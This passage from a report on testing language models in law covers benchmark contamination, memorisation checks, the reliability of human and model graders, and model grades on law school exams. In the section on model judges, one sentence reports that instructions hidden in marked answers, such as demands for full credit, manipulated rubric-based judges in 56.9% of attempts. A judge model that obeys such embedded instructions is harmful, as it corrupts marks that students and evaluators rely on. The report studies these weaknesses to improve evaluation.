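Depending on the letter, GPT-4o scored 25% to 29%, GPT-5.1 47% to 57%, and Gemini 3 Pro 91% to 92%. The newer models have probably seen more of SARA. But an original sentence may also read more naturally than a copy with replaced words. The correction can't remove that advantage because the quiz that measured the models' habits contained no originals. The percentages also don't show how much of a model's SARA score comes from memory.

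Reddy and Karmakar used a test that is harder to pass by judging style. They took questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects including law, hid one wrong answer in each, and asked six models to supply it. Knowing the subject helps little, since a wrong answer could be almost anything. On average, the models reproduced the hidden answer word for word 14% of the time. The paper's headline figure, that 72.5% of questions show signs of memorisation, is less convincing because it also counts partial matches and questions where the model restored a single missing word. A fluent reader can often do that without having seen the question.

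A test can be contaminated for one model but not for another. *RefineBench* (2025), a test that includes California bar exam questions, reports contamination of 0.1% for its questions and 0.5% for its reference answers. But the check used LLaMA2-13B, a model from 2023, and some of the test's other material came out in 2025, so these figures provide almost no evidence about contamination in newer models.

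### Changing the numbers

A model that recognises a question may still work out the answer. Kordjamshidi and colleagues therefore also changed the numbers in SARA's stories, its statutes, or both, and recalculated the correct answers with a logic program. The table shows the results for questions where the model had to judge whether a numerical claim was true.

| Model | Original | New numbers in story | New numbers in statute | Both |
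|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 86% | 84% | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 98% | 85% | 85% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 95% | 83% | 84% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 80% | 81% | 80% |

GPT-5 scored 18 points higher than GPT-4o on the original questions but 7 points lower with both sets of numbers changed. Rewording other questions without changing any numbers made little difference. Kordjamshidi and colleagues conclude that contamination substantially inflates the scores of leading models.

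But the altered questions may also be harder. The false claims in the versions with new story numbers were only about 1% to 5% away from the correct tax, so a small arithmetic error could easily lead a model to accept one. Scores fell less when models had to calculate the tax themselves. With both sets of numbers changed, GPT-5 fell from 80% to 74% and Gemini 3 Pro from 81% to 73%. GPT-5.1 fell further, from 82% to 66%, although it had recognised far fewer of the original SARA questions than Gemini 3 Pro. If memory were the main cause, we would expect Gemini 3 Pro to have lost more than GPT-5.1.

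Reddy and Karmakar also reworded questions but got a different result. When they described the people, things or events in MMLU's law questions indirectly instead of naming them, average accuracy fell from 63.5% to 43.7%. But the test used about 17 questions, and a model also had to work out what each indirect description referred to. GPT-4o wrote the new versions, and any change it made to a question's meaning could have made the original answer wrong.

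### Changing the names

Names may also help a model recall an answer. Arvin (2025), in *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs*, tested this with CaseHOLD, a set of 5,314 questions from American court opinions. When judges cite an earlier case, they often add a short summary of its holding, the point of law that the court decided. Each question removes one of these summaries, and the model has to choose it from five options. Choosing a holding is a small part of what students do when they argue from precedents. The original opinions are also all public, so a model may have seen them in training.

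Arvin tested eight models, and GPT-4o did best, with a macro F1 of 0.744. Arvin then had the smaller GPT-4o mini replace the case names, dates, page numbers and courts with invented ones, while the legal discussion stayed the same. In one passage, the 1997 case *Harmon v. OKI Sys.* became *Taylor v. XYZ Corp.*, with a citation that doesn't exist.

With the false citations, GPT-4o's macro F1 fell only to 0.728, and 88% of its answers stayed the same. It should have done much worse if it had been recalling holdings by case name, so this is good evidence against the simplest kind of recall. Arvin calls the result inconclusive, which is fair, because the changes affected only about 10% of a typical passage. A model that had memorised an opinion could still have recognised it from the rest.

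The citations may also have mattered little. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) replaced the legal authority in each question with an unrelated one and kept the facts the same. They used each model's internal activity to track how its verdict developed. Across seven open models, the verdict changed in at most 21.7% of the CaseHOLD questions, compared with 30% to 76.7% of questions from the European Court of Human Rights and the US Supreme Court.

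When Sadhu and colleagues required the models to name the governing authority, the models named the right one at least two thirds of the time. A correct citation is therefore weak evidence that the model relied on the source. Ignoring the citation isn't always a mistake on CaseHOLD, since the surrounding discussion often points to the right summary. But it means Arvin may have removed information GPT-4o was not using by altering the names.

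The 12% of answers that changed, roughly 640, are also hard to interpret because some might have changed even if Arvin had rerun the original test. Arvin set the temperature to zero to prevent this, but that setting does not guarantee identical answers.

### The same question twenty times

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme repeatedly gave models the same 500 legal disputes. The disputes came from federal appeals in which one judge had dissented, so each had a serious argument on both sides. OpenAI's o1 model summarised the facts and the best arguments for each party. It also changed the names, because the models being tested had almost certainly seen the original opinions.

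Each model answered every question 20 times at temperature zero. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme called a model unstable on a question if its 20 answers did not all favour the same party.

| Model | Unstable questions | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

They also gave 50 of the questions to o1, whose temperature they could not set to zero, and it was unstable on 14. All of these models are old now, so the rates are mainly useful as a warning about method, because a test that asks each question once hides this instability. For example, if a model favours one party in 14 of 20 answers, a researcher who asks the question twice has a 42% chance (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) of getting two different winners.

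The results show little sign that the models recalled the decisions. If they had, their answers would have matched the court's far more than 54% of the time. The new names and shortened facts may have prevented recall, or the models may never have memorised the outcomes.

Instability doesn't show that a model can't reason, either. A legal expert compared pairs of answers that had reached opposite conclusions and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed in the weight they gave to the arguments. In one case about limits on commercial speech, the result depended on whether a restriction went further than necessary. A law teacher might give good marks to both answers, as with opposite answers on whether Dana's scooter was a mobility aid.

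The same behaviour would clearly be a fault on a question with one right answer, such as whether the scooter's top speed is above ten miles an hour. The rates for divided appeals can't show how common the behaviour is on such questions. *Prompting from the bench* (2025), a study of how models interpret legal language, points out that predicting the winner of a case means accounting for all its issues, while many legal questions concern the meaning of a single term.

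### Changing the rule

New names and numbers leave most of the law as it was. A harder test is to change the rule itself and see whether the model follows it. Doyle and Tucker, in *Using Differences in State Law to Test Whether LLMs Reason or Remember*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, used the fact that American states often answer the same legal question differently. They compared three kinds of rule:

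- a majority rule, which most states follow
- a minority rule, which only a few states follow
- a hypothetical rule, which no state follows

Majority rules presumably appear most often in training text, minority rules less often, and hypothetical rules hardly ever. The experiment covered damages, hearsay, and noncompete agreements, in which employees promise not to work for a competitor. For each area, Doyle and Tucker wrote 8 to 12 straightforward fact patterns in which the correct result was certain and depended on which rule applied. They used a fixed prompt to give the model a rule and a fact pattern and tell it to act as a legal expert answering an exam question.

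Suppose Rowan, a baker, promises not to work for another bakery within five miles for six months after leaving. Rowan quits after three years and joins a bakery two miles away. Under the usual rule, which enforces reasonable restrictions, the old employer probably wins. Rowan wins under a rule that makes all noncompete agreements void, and also under a made-up rule that enforces them only against people who worked for the employer for at least ten years. Using the last two rules takes no legal knowledge beyond what is in the prompt, but a model that applies the usual rule instead will get both cases wrong.

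The frontier models in the experiment did best on majority rules, worst on minority rules and in between on hypothetical ones. They should have done about equally well on all three if they simply applied whatever rule they received. If only familiarity mattered, they should have done better on minority rules than on hypothetical ones.

Doyle and Tucker draw two conclusions from this order. Models score higher on majority rules, which suggests that performance may depend on how closely a task resembles the training text. The low scores on minority rules suggest that a common rule interferes when a model tries to apply a less common one that contradicts it.

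Interference alone does not explain the whole order of the scores, because a hypothetical rule also contradicts the majority rule. One possible explanation is that a real minority rule shares much of the majority rule's vocabulary and legal writers often discuss the two together, while a made-up rule may be strange enough that the model has to rely on the prompt. The order of the scores fits this explanation but does not prove it.

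Minority rules could also be harder to apply. Courts and legislatures add conditions and exceptions to real rules over many years, whereas researchers can make an invented rule short and simple. Using the same stories with every rule controls for the difficulty of the facts but not for the difficulty of the rules. Scores might also depend on how often the correct answer is no. GPT-3 answered far too often that a provision applied, so a model with the same tendency would do badly on any rule whose correct answer was usually no.

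The small number of fact patterns also limits what the scores can show. A single answer changes one model's score in one area of law by 8 to 13 percentage points, depending on how many fact patterns there are. The abstract ranks the scores but doesn't give the gaps between them, so it isn't enough to judge how reliably the score for hypothetical rules falls in the middle.

Researchers could separate interference from difficulty by choosing minority rules that are simpler than the majority rule. For example, a complete ban on noncompete agreements is easier to apply than a test of reasonableness. If models still did worse with the ban, complexity could not be the reason. Researchers could also give the same questions to law students who had not yet studied the subject, to see whether they find the minority rules harder.

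Doyle and Tucker had already found that models can still answer incorrectly when the prompt contains a clear rule. In *If You Give an LLM a Legal Practice Guide* (2024), they gave models excerpts from lawyers' how-to manuals. The excerpts tended to help, but the models still often failed straightforward questions that any lawyer with the same excerpts should have answered correctly. Performance varied unpredictably between models and areas of law, and o1 and o3-mini were not consistently better. This makes it less surprising that models misapplied some rules, though it doesn't explain why they did worst on minority rules.

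### Other cases of familiar rules getting in the way

A similar problem appears in Chinese law. A new Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021, but the old law still governs many disputes about earlier events. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the facts of real cases and asked which provisions applied. They scored each model's list by its overlap with the provisions the court had cited, with 1 for a perfect match.

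Every model scored above 0.70 on cases under the new code and below 0.25 on cases under the old law. Most errors came from citing the new code where the old law governed. The models did not apply the rules to the facts even though they could recall them. They identified which statute a provision came from 88% to 100% of the time, and all scored above 80% on questions about when each law applies.

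A mild hint about the timing of laws raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the old-law cases from about 0.14 to about 0.5, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored at most 0.13. The models may apply current law by default, which is sensible for most questions. How often each law appears in training text may not explain this tendency, since some of the old statutes had been in force for many years.

Chess gives a clearer example. In atomic chess, a capture also blows up the neighbouring pieces, so a strong move in ordinary chess can be disastrous. In *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, Co and Konuganti chose 200 positions where the best move in ordinary chess is disastrous under atomic rules. Mistakes by Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reduced their chances of winning 2.1 to 4.6 times as much under atomic rules as under ordinary ones, though more reasoning narrowed the gap.

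Models don't always depart from the law they are given. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by the same researchers in which GPT consistently followed the relevant precedent, whether or not the defendant was described sympathetically. Students behaved similarly, while professional judges were more easily swayed. But the experiment tested the effect of sympathy, and did not test whether GPT would follow a precedent that conflicted with a more familiar rule.

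### What each defence rules out

Test-makers have several ways to make recall less useful, and each blocks a different kind.

| Defence | What it rules out | What can still help the model |
|---|---|---|
| Changing names and citations | Finding the answer through a case name | Recognising the rest of the text |
| Changing numbers | Repeating a remembered result | Remembering the method |
| Inventing the law | Having seen the rule | Having seen similar problems |
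| Writing a new exam | Having seen that exam | Knowing the rule and older exams |
| Keeping items private | Reading a published copy | Leaks, and knowing the rule |

Anonymising takes little effort, but it is the weakest of these methods when the story stays the same, as it presumably did in Peoples's workbook exercises. Invented law is much stronger. The synthetic statutes about "rolangs" also avoid interference from what a model already knows, because there is no real law about rolangs. A hypothetical noncompete rule can conflict with real noncompete law, so it tests whether a model can put aside what it has learned.

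Doyle and Tucker note that law exams also use hypothetical rules. A professor can set an exam in an imaginary state, as Fischl and Paul do with Oz, and expect students to apply its law even if every case they studied came out differently. A student who answers with the usual rule loses marks for not reading the question.

Newly written finals are realistic classroom exams, but they guard against recall only if a model's training ended before the exam became public. Even then, the model may have read the same professor's old exams, and the new one may closely resemble them.

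Private test questions can stay useful for longer, although they are hard to keep secret. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that copies of new benchmarks spread quickly, and that even restricted ones can leak indirectly, for example when developers train one model on another's output. A researcher who tests a commercial model through its maker's service also has to send the maker the questions. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are fair or the answer key is right.

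## Who marks the answers, and can the marks be trusted?

Keeping a question out of a model's training text achieves little if the marking is unreliable. Researchers mark legal answers in four main ways. A program compares the answer with a key, an expert marks it against a rubric, or a model judge does the marking in the expert's place. In the fourth method, called blind preference, an expert picks the better of two answers without knowing who wrote them.

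### One answer, four marks

Exception (a) in the Elm Park statute does not cover Dana's scooter, because the scooter's top speed is over the limit. A model asked whether the exception applies might write, "No. Dana was riding at 8 miles an hour, which is dangerously fast among people on foot." The conclusion is right but the reasoning is wrong, because Dana's actual speed is irrelevant.

An answer key gives this answer full marks because its conclusion is correct. A rubric might offer one point for stating that the exception depends on top speed, one for using the figure of 15 and one for the conclusion, so the answer would get one point out of three. A model judge with the same rubric should give the same score. But if it is prompted only to rate how clear and persuasive the analysis is, it may give a high mark to an answer that sounds sensible and mentions safety.

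With blind preference, an answer's result depends on the answer it is compared with. Suppose the other answer reads: "Yes. The exception depends on top speed, and Dana never went above 8." It would also get one point under the rubric, for naming the right test. One professor might prefer the first answer because it wouldn't mislead Dana about the fine. Another might prefer the second because its writer had at least read the exception. Neither preference would show that both answers are poor.

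Answer keys take little effort to use, so scores based on them are usually the most up to date. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5 led a public leaderboard for LegalBench, a set of tasks assembled by Guha and colleagues, with 88.56%. The top ten models were within 1.6 percentage points of one another.

Rubrics differ in how specific they are. Peoples used the same eight categories for every exercise, while the three-point rubric for Dana's scooter fits only that question. In *SoK* (2026), a survey of how people and models grade legal answers, Nagl finds that a rubric written for the particular task does the most to bring a model judge's marks close to a human's. In one study Nagl cites, open models graded German criminal-law essays without a sample solution or rubric, and their grades barely correlated with human grades.

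### How far do law professors agree?

Seventeen American law professors graded the same essays in 1968 without a scoring guide. According to Nagl, the reliability of a single professor's grades was 0.58, and the reliability of the average of all 17 was 0.96. Reliability here is roughly the share of the variation in grades that comes from differences between the essays rather than between the markers.

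The two figures are consistent with each other. If r is the reliability of one marker, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of k markers:

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.58, this gives 0.96 for 17 markers (k = 17) and 0.81 for three. A research team that wants dependable marks therefore needs several markers for each answer, which is expensive when an expert needs half an hour to mark one essay.

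More recent German evidence is similar. In one study, 15 or 16 markers graded each of 15 scripts from a beginners' mock exam. They had a model solution but no points scheme. On a scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest grades for the same script were 6.47 points apart on average. Two markers chosen at random would differ by less, about 2 points if the grades follow a bell curve.

A points scheme helps markers agree. In another German mock exam, the grades spread over 5.25 points among markers without a scheme and 2.94 points among markers with one. But markers using the same rubric can still interpret it differently or mark more or less severely. Nagl also cites research showing that grades rise with an essay's length, legible handwriting and legal jargon. Language models readily produce long, lawyerly prose, so the effects of length and jargon could favour them.

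Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that an exam answer has a single correct grade. He suggests in the law school's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* that "there's a distribution of reasonable grades" for every exam. He adds that the first scripts in a batch influence the grades of later ones, that markers get tired, and that law schools do not seem to train professors to grade.

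These disagreements limit how closely any marker can match a single professor. Even if a model judge's grades were identical to the average grades of a very large number of professors, they would correlate with one professor's grades at only about 0.76, the square root of 0.58. A correlation below 0.76 does not necessarily mean the model judge is bad, and a higher one may mean it has learned that professor's habits.

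### LEXam and its 340 exams

*LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2026) is a large test that combines answer keys with model judges. It uses 340 exams from 116 courses at the University of Zurich. The exams date from 2016 to 2023 and came from the university's public website, so models may well have seen them in training.

Versions of the paper give different totals. This report uses the later total of 7,537 questions, with 2,841 open and 4,696 multiple-choice. The earlier total of 4,886 includes the same number of open questions but only 2,045 multiple-choice ones.

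An open question in LEXam averages 174 words, and the professor's reference answer averages 247. Fan and colleagues also supply guidance on the expected reasoning, such as spotting the issue, recalling the rule and applying it. More than four fifths of the open test questions are in German, and 63% concern Swiss law. Swiss law schools emphasise applying general rules to facts more than arguing from precedent, so LEXam probably tests rule-based and statutory reasoning more than analogy.

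The multiple-choice questions look less like the original exams. Fan and colleagues took lists of legal statements, each true or false, and wrote answer options that each give a different combination of statements as the true ones. Five statements have 32 possible combinations, so a question can offer 4, 8, 16 or all 32 without any change to the law or the facts.

Both models scored much lower when the questions had more options. On 385 questions with five statements each, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.6% with 4 options and 35.6% with 32, while GPT-4o fell from 53.7% to 21.8%. With 4 options, a model can often eliminate the wrong ones by being sure of two or three statements, but with 32 it has to judge all five correctly. If its errors are independent, Gemini's 35.6% corresponds to judging about 81% of single statements correctly (0.81⁵ ≈ 0.35). Gemini's three figures all describe the same knowledge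 of the law, so an accuracy figure from an answer key means little unless the format is also reported.

On the main set of multiple-choice questions, GPT-5 scored 62.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 58.0% and GPT-4.1 54.4%. The open questions produced these scores out of 100:

| Model | Score on open questions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.8 |
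| GPT-5 mini | 60.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o | 56.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 55.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0 |

All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so the table doesn't show what the strongest current ones can do. Oddly, Gemini 3 Pro scored 12 points lower than its predecessor. It may have reasoned worse, or its answers may have differed more from the professors' in length or structure, but we can't tell which from the scores.

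### How the LEXam judges work

Three language models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B, mark every open answer. They use a prompt that two of the researchers, both with doctoral-level legal training, refined until they were satisfied with GPT-4o's marking. The models are instructed to compare each answer with the structure of the professor's reference answer and to penalise legal mistakes such as false citations. The final mark is the lowest of the three, so an answer marked 8, 7 and 5 out of 10 gets 5.

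Taking the lowest mark reduces favouritism. GPT-4o is both a judge and one of the models under test, and it was the most generous of the four judges that Fan and colleagues compared in a separate check. Under this rule, it can't raise its own score above the lower of the other two judges' marks. But one mistaken judge can also give a good answer a low score. If DeepSeek-V3 fails to recognise a sound argument that the professor did not think of, its low mark stands even if the other two judges mark the answer higher.

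To check the judges, three legal experts independently marked 50 randomly chosen answers on a scale of 0 to 10. All three had a Swiss master's degree in law and had completed or were working on a doctorate. Between pairs of experts, the marks had an average correlation of 0.70 and differed by an average of 1.95 points. Their weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.49. It is lower than the correlation partly because differences in severity also reduce it. A strict expert and a lenient one can rank the answers in the same order but give them different marks.

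Fan and colleagues then removed one expert at a time and checked whether that expert's mark or the combined judge's was closer to the average of the other two experts' marks. The judge's was closer on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers for the three experts respectively. By this test, replacing any one of the experts with the judge would have brought the marks closer together.

This is good evidence that the judge marks like a typical expert. But the test favours typical marking, so an expert who notices a mistake that the other two missed would do worse. The largest gaps between judges and experts were on answers where the experts also disagreed, so the average mark for a model is more trustworthy than the mark for any one answer. The published margins of about half a point account only for the choice of questions, not for errors by the judges, which could raise or lower every score.

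Student scores would show how good a mark of 70 out of 100 is, but they were unavailable, which Fan and colleagues attribute to institutional restrictions. The multiple-choice questions had no past scores because students had not taken them in that format. Fan and colleagues report a separate experiment on human performance instead. The exam records therefore can't show whether GPT-5's answers would have passed or where they would have ranked.

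### When model judges get it wrong

A Polish experiment shows that a model can badly overmark legal work. Three models took the written test for membership of the National Board of Appeal, which hears public-procurement disputes, and each drafted a judgment. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad (2025)* reports that GPT-4o, with the official criteria and the correct legal analysis in its prompt, then gave the drafts 85, 88 and 90 points out of 100. The human examining committee had given them between 8 and 37, according to Nagl, and failed all three for fundamental errors.

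The judge was given the right solution, so lack of information does not explain the result. Perhaps it added up points for the many things the drafts did adequately, while the committee treated one serious error as enough to fail a draft. A lawyer would understand the committee's approach, since a well-organised judgment that decides the case wrongly is useless. The experiment used only three drafts and a judge that is now old, so it shows that such failures happen but not how often.

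*Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) checked a model judge against official marks for the Brazilian bar exam, and the judge's marks were close to the human examiners'. Because graded scripts are scarce, the check used three that candidates had shared on a preparatory course's website. All three had passed, with official marks of 10, 8.15 and 6.1 out of 10, so the check could not show whether the judge would also pass a script that deserved to fail.

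Model judges that rely on a reference answer have particular trouble with unexpected arguments. On a German benchmark that Nagl helped to build, the model judge and the human markers disagreed most about presentation and about results reached by a different route from the reference solution. In a study of the Thai bar exam, three examiners disagreed about how to mark answers where the grading rules were silent. Of 26 model judges, 22 gave marks that matched or came close to the majority's reading, and none matched the minority's, which was also defensible. Using more model judges would not have helped, since they tended to agree with one another.

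Language models can also be manipulated by instructions in the answers they mark, such as a demand for full credit, that a human examiner would dismiss. Nagl cites an experiment in which such instructions, hidden in an answer, succeeded in 56.9% of attempts against judges with rubrics.

### "Grading Machines" and a correlation of 0.93

The tests above mostly use models to grade answers written by models. Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues (2026) used a model to grade real students' exams in *Grading Machines*. The project began when Posner and a research assistant had ChatGPT grade a Contracts exam months after the students had received their grades, and found that its marks were close to Posner's. A larger team then used GPT-5 to regrade final exams in civil procedure, contracts, torts and corporations from top-30 US law schools.

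Nagl reports that, across four exams with 205 scripts, the correlation between GPT-5's marks and the professor's was 0.78 to 0.93 with a detailed rubric and 0.66 to 0.80 with a simple prompt. Marking each element of the rubric separately did not improve the match.

A correlation of 0.93 is higher than the 0.76 that a perfectly average marker would reach with one professor if professors today disagree as much as those in 1968. The comparison is rough because the exams are different, but it suggests that GPT-5 used the rubrics to match what these particular professors wanted, which is a narrower achievement than judging whether a legal answer is good. Posner similarly argues that a more structured rubric makes the model follow one professor's approach more closely and leaves less room for a creative answer.

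A model's marks can also correlate highly with a professor's and still be very different. Suppose a professor gives four students 50, 60, 70 and 80, and a model gives them 65, 75, 85 and 95. The correlation is exactly 1 because each of the model's marks is 15 points higher. But if the pass mark is 65, the professor fails two students and the model fails none. The correlation would also be 1 if the model gave 62, 64, 66 and 68, although the gaps between students would shrink from 10 points to 2.

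If the school grades on a curve and one marker grades the whole class, a constant difference like the first doesn't affect grades, because the students' ranks stay the same. But a correlation below 1 changes some ranks. If both sets of marks follow a bell curve and their correlation is r, the two markers place a share of arccos(r) / π of the students on opposite sides of the middle of the class. That is 12% of the class when r is 0.93 and 22% when r is 0.78. In a class of 80, even the best of these results would move nine or ten students across the middle.

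When the researchers reviewed the largest disagreements between the professors' marks and GPT-5's, they found mistakes by both. On the one question that a professor marked twice, the professor's two sets of marks were closer to each other than to GPT-5's, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

Cope and colleagues suggest using models to check a professor's grading and to give students feedback on practice exams. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, told the ABA Journal that professors should grade on their own first and then look for discrepancies with the AI's grades, while another professor lets the AI grade first. Schwarcz's order is safer because second markers tend to give a grade close to one they have already seen.

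### Professors choosing between two answers

Blind preference, in which graders choose the answer they prefer without knowing who wrote it, needs no rubric. Authorship has to be hidden because lawyers' opinions of a text depend on who they think wrote it. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), lawyers and law students rated legal documents labelled as human work as more correct than documents labelled as AI-generated. They also generally preferred a long version to a short one.

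The best-known blind comparison in law teaching is the Stanford study mentioned earlier, *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Nyarko, Salinas and colleagues, 2026). Sixteen law professors who taught contracts wrote 40 questions of the kind students ask after class, answered one another's questions, and then compared pairs of anonymous answers. In 2,918 comparisons between a human answer and an AI answer, they preferred the AI answer 75.33% of the time. They flagged 3.53% of the AI answers as harmful to a student's learning, compared with 12.06% of the professors' answers.

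Style could also explain the marks, since AI answers tend to be long, orderly and confident. According to Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, the researchers adjusted the AI answers to match the length and structure of the human ones. They also removed phrases that would have identified the AI, such as a warning that it was not a lawyer.

The researchers then tested whether the remaining differences in length and other surface features could explain the preference. Julian Nyarko says in Stanford Law School's podcast interview *When AI Outperforms Law Professors* that these features explained part of the AI's advantage but left a sizeable gap. Nyarko's impression is that the AI answers were more complete and covered more exceptions, while the professors often went straight to the point.

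That impression fits the conditions of the study. The professors had limited time and answered without doing any research, as they would in office hours. With more time, they might have covered the exceptions too. The result shows that a model gives better quick answers than most professors do, which matters to students who have a question when no professor is available. It is weaker evidence about who would write the better exam answer, because the questions were short and nobody had to find the issues in a long story.

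The number of comparisons also makes the study look larger than it is, because the same 16 people judged answers to the same 40 questions. If the professors happened to answer one question badly, it would count against them in many comparisons. Still, all 16 judges preferred the AI answers on average, so the result does not depend on a few people who strongly favored them. The 75% figure does not mean that the AI answers were 75% correct or three times as good, since a narrow preference counts the same as an overwhelming one.

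### Rubrics against overall judgement

If professors can recognise a better answer without a rubric, the rubric may be missing something. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JudgmentBench* with practising lawyers and 30 tasks from commercial legal work, such as revising a contract clause or analysing a court order. For each task, the researchers varied the prompt to make Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels of quality. This gave them an intended ranking that did not depend on marking, either with or without a rubric.

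The lawyers supplied 1,539 scores using detailed rubrics and 1,530 preferences between pairs of answers. Yang and colleagues measured how well each method recovered the intended order, using a rank correlation that is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. The correlation was 0.908 for the preferences and 0.150 for the rubric scores. The preferences also took the lawyers less than half as much time.

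Single preferences were much less accurate than the combined ones. One comparison matched the intended order 67% of the time, compared with 54% for rubric scores and 50% for guessing. The combined preferences did so well because there were about 51 for each task, or 17 for each pair of answers if spread evenly. If each of 17 independent preferences has a 67% chance of being right, the majority is right more than 90% of the time. A researcher who asks only one lawyer to compare two answers should expect many mistakes.

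Nyarko, who also worked on this study, thinks it shows that the quality of such legal work may be more like the quality of art, which people recognise without being able to say what makes it good. A less interesting explanation is that a prompt for worse work may make everything about an answer slightly worse, including its polish, which a reader notices at once. But if both versions of a memo mention a particular clause, both get the rubric's point for it. In real exams, one student may spot an issue that another misses entirely, and a rubric is good at catching that.

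The evidence from exams is less favourable to pairwise preferences. Cope and colleagues also had GPT-5 compare students' scripts in pairs, using the professor's rubric, and the results matched the professor's grades no better than ordinary rubric marking did. However, *JudgmentBench* measured agreement with an order that the researchers had built into the answers, while *Grading Machines* measured agreement with grades from the same professors who had written the rubrics, which gives rubrics a natural advantage.

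## How do models compare with students on the same exams?

A law professor's grade is an imperfect measure, but it allows a model to be compared with a class of students who answered the same questions. Most tests of language models have no such comparison group. The professor can mark the model's answers along with the students' and place them on the same curve. Professors at the University of Minnesota did this within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and a few other law schools have done it since.

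### ChatGPT at Minnesota

For *ChatGPT Goes to Law School* (2023), Choi, Hickman and colleagues used the December 2022 version of ChatGPT to answer four final exams, with 95 multiple-choice questions and 12 essay questions in all. One professor generated the essay answers from a standard set of prompts and formatted them to look like students' work. Colleagues then graded the shuffled scripts without knowing which was ChatGPT's. The Taxation exam needed no blind grading because it was entirely multiple choice. The professors removed ChatGPT's scripts and recalculated the curve before settling the students' grades.

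| Course | Format | ChatGPT's grade | Rank in class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Law | Essays, 25 multiple-choice questions | B | 36th of 40 |
| Employee Benefits | Essays | B- | 18th of 19 |
| Taxation | 60 multiple-choice questions | C- | 66th of 67 |
| Torts | Essays, 10 multiple-choice questions | C- | 75th of 75 |

These grades average a C+, which at Minnesota is enough to graduate but low enough for academic probation. The grades look better than the ranks because professors graded on a curve that averaged about a B+ and did not have to give anyone less than a B. In Constitutional Law, ChatGPT got a B although it outscored only four students. The students were also strong, since 99% of the school's 2022 graduates passed the bar exam on their first attempt.

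ChatGPT did better on the essays than on the multiple-choice questions. On average it reached the 17th percentile on essays, meaning it beat about 17% of the students, and the 7th percentile on multiple choice. It did worse on multiple choice partly because of its poor arithmetic. On the Taxation exam, it answered 8 of the 29 mathematical questions correctly, about what guessing would produce, and 16 of the other 31.

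But it also got 21 of the 25 Constitutional Law questions right, or 84%. That would have looked like a good result without student scores for comparison, but it left the model well behind most of the class. Its 7th-percentile ranking is an average over three exams, so its percentile in Constitutional Law can't have been higher than about the 22nd, even if every student beat it on the other two.

ChatGPT's essays stated legal rules accurately in clean, well-organised prose, perhaps polished enough to look suspicious in a timed exam. In a Torts question about a homeowner whose Halloween decoration injured a trick-or-treater, it listed the elements of negligence and correctly described the owner's duty to visitors. It was much worse at finding issues, and clearly identified only one of five on the Constitutional Law issue-spotter. In Torts, it wrote that liability depended on whether the defendant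 had caused the injury, but did not consider whether the facts suggested this.

Some of ChatGPT's mistakes came from not knowing what the course had taught. The Constitutional Law class covered federalism and the separation of powers, but ChatGPT kept discussing due process and the taking of private property, which are prominent topics in the field generally. When the prompt listed the course's cases by name, ChatGPT relied heavily on a different case with the same name as one of them. A student who had been to class would be unlikely to make that mistake, and it reveals little about the ability to reason.

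Choi and colleagues deliberately kept the prompts general. For long essays, they asked ChatGPT for an introduction and a table of contents, then for each section in turn. On the multiple-choice questions, ChatGPT got 44 right when asked for a chain of reasoning and 51 with a plain request, but the difference was not statistically significant. A student who adapted the prompts to each course might have got better answers from the same model.

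### Three rounds at Maryland

The University of Maryland's law school has repeated the exercise with newer models. Andrew Blair-Stanek, who also worked on the SARA tax questions, had GPT-4-turbo take nine exams from the fall of 2023. The grades in Maryland Carey Law's *Lawless Playground* ranged from B+ to D. Blair-Stanek called the results underwhelming, though they were better than an earlier GPT model's from the previous semester.

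In spring 2025, Blair-Stanek and six colleagues gave their exams to OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers. TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* reports that three of o3's eight grades were A+. Its highest grades were in constitutional law, property and the legal profession, according to Brown's *AI Is Crushing Law School Exams* (2025). A year later, the professors tested GPT-5.5 at a new, higher reasoning-effort setting.

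| Model | Term | Grades on the students' curve |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | Fall 2023 | three B+, one B, three B-, one C+, one D |
| o3 | Spring 2025 | three A+, one A, one A-, two B+, one B |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | two A+, three A, two A-, one B+ |

One entry for GPT-5.5 is partly a guess. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* lists "three As, two As", which makes sense only if one group is missing a minus sign. The second group is probably the A-minuses, because the rest of the list runs from the highest grade to the lowest.

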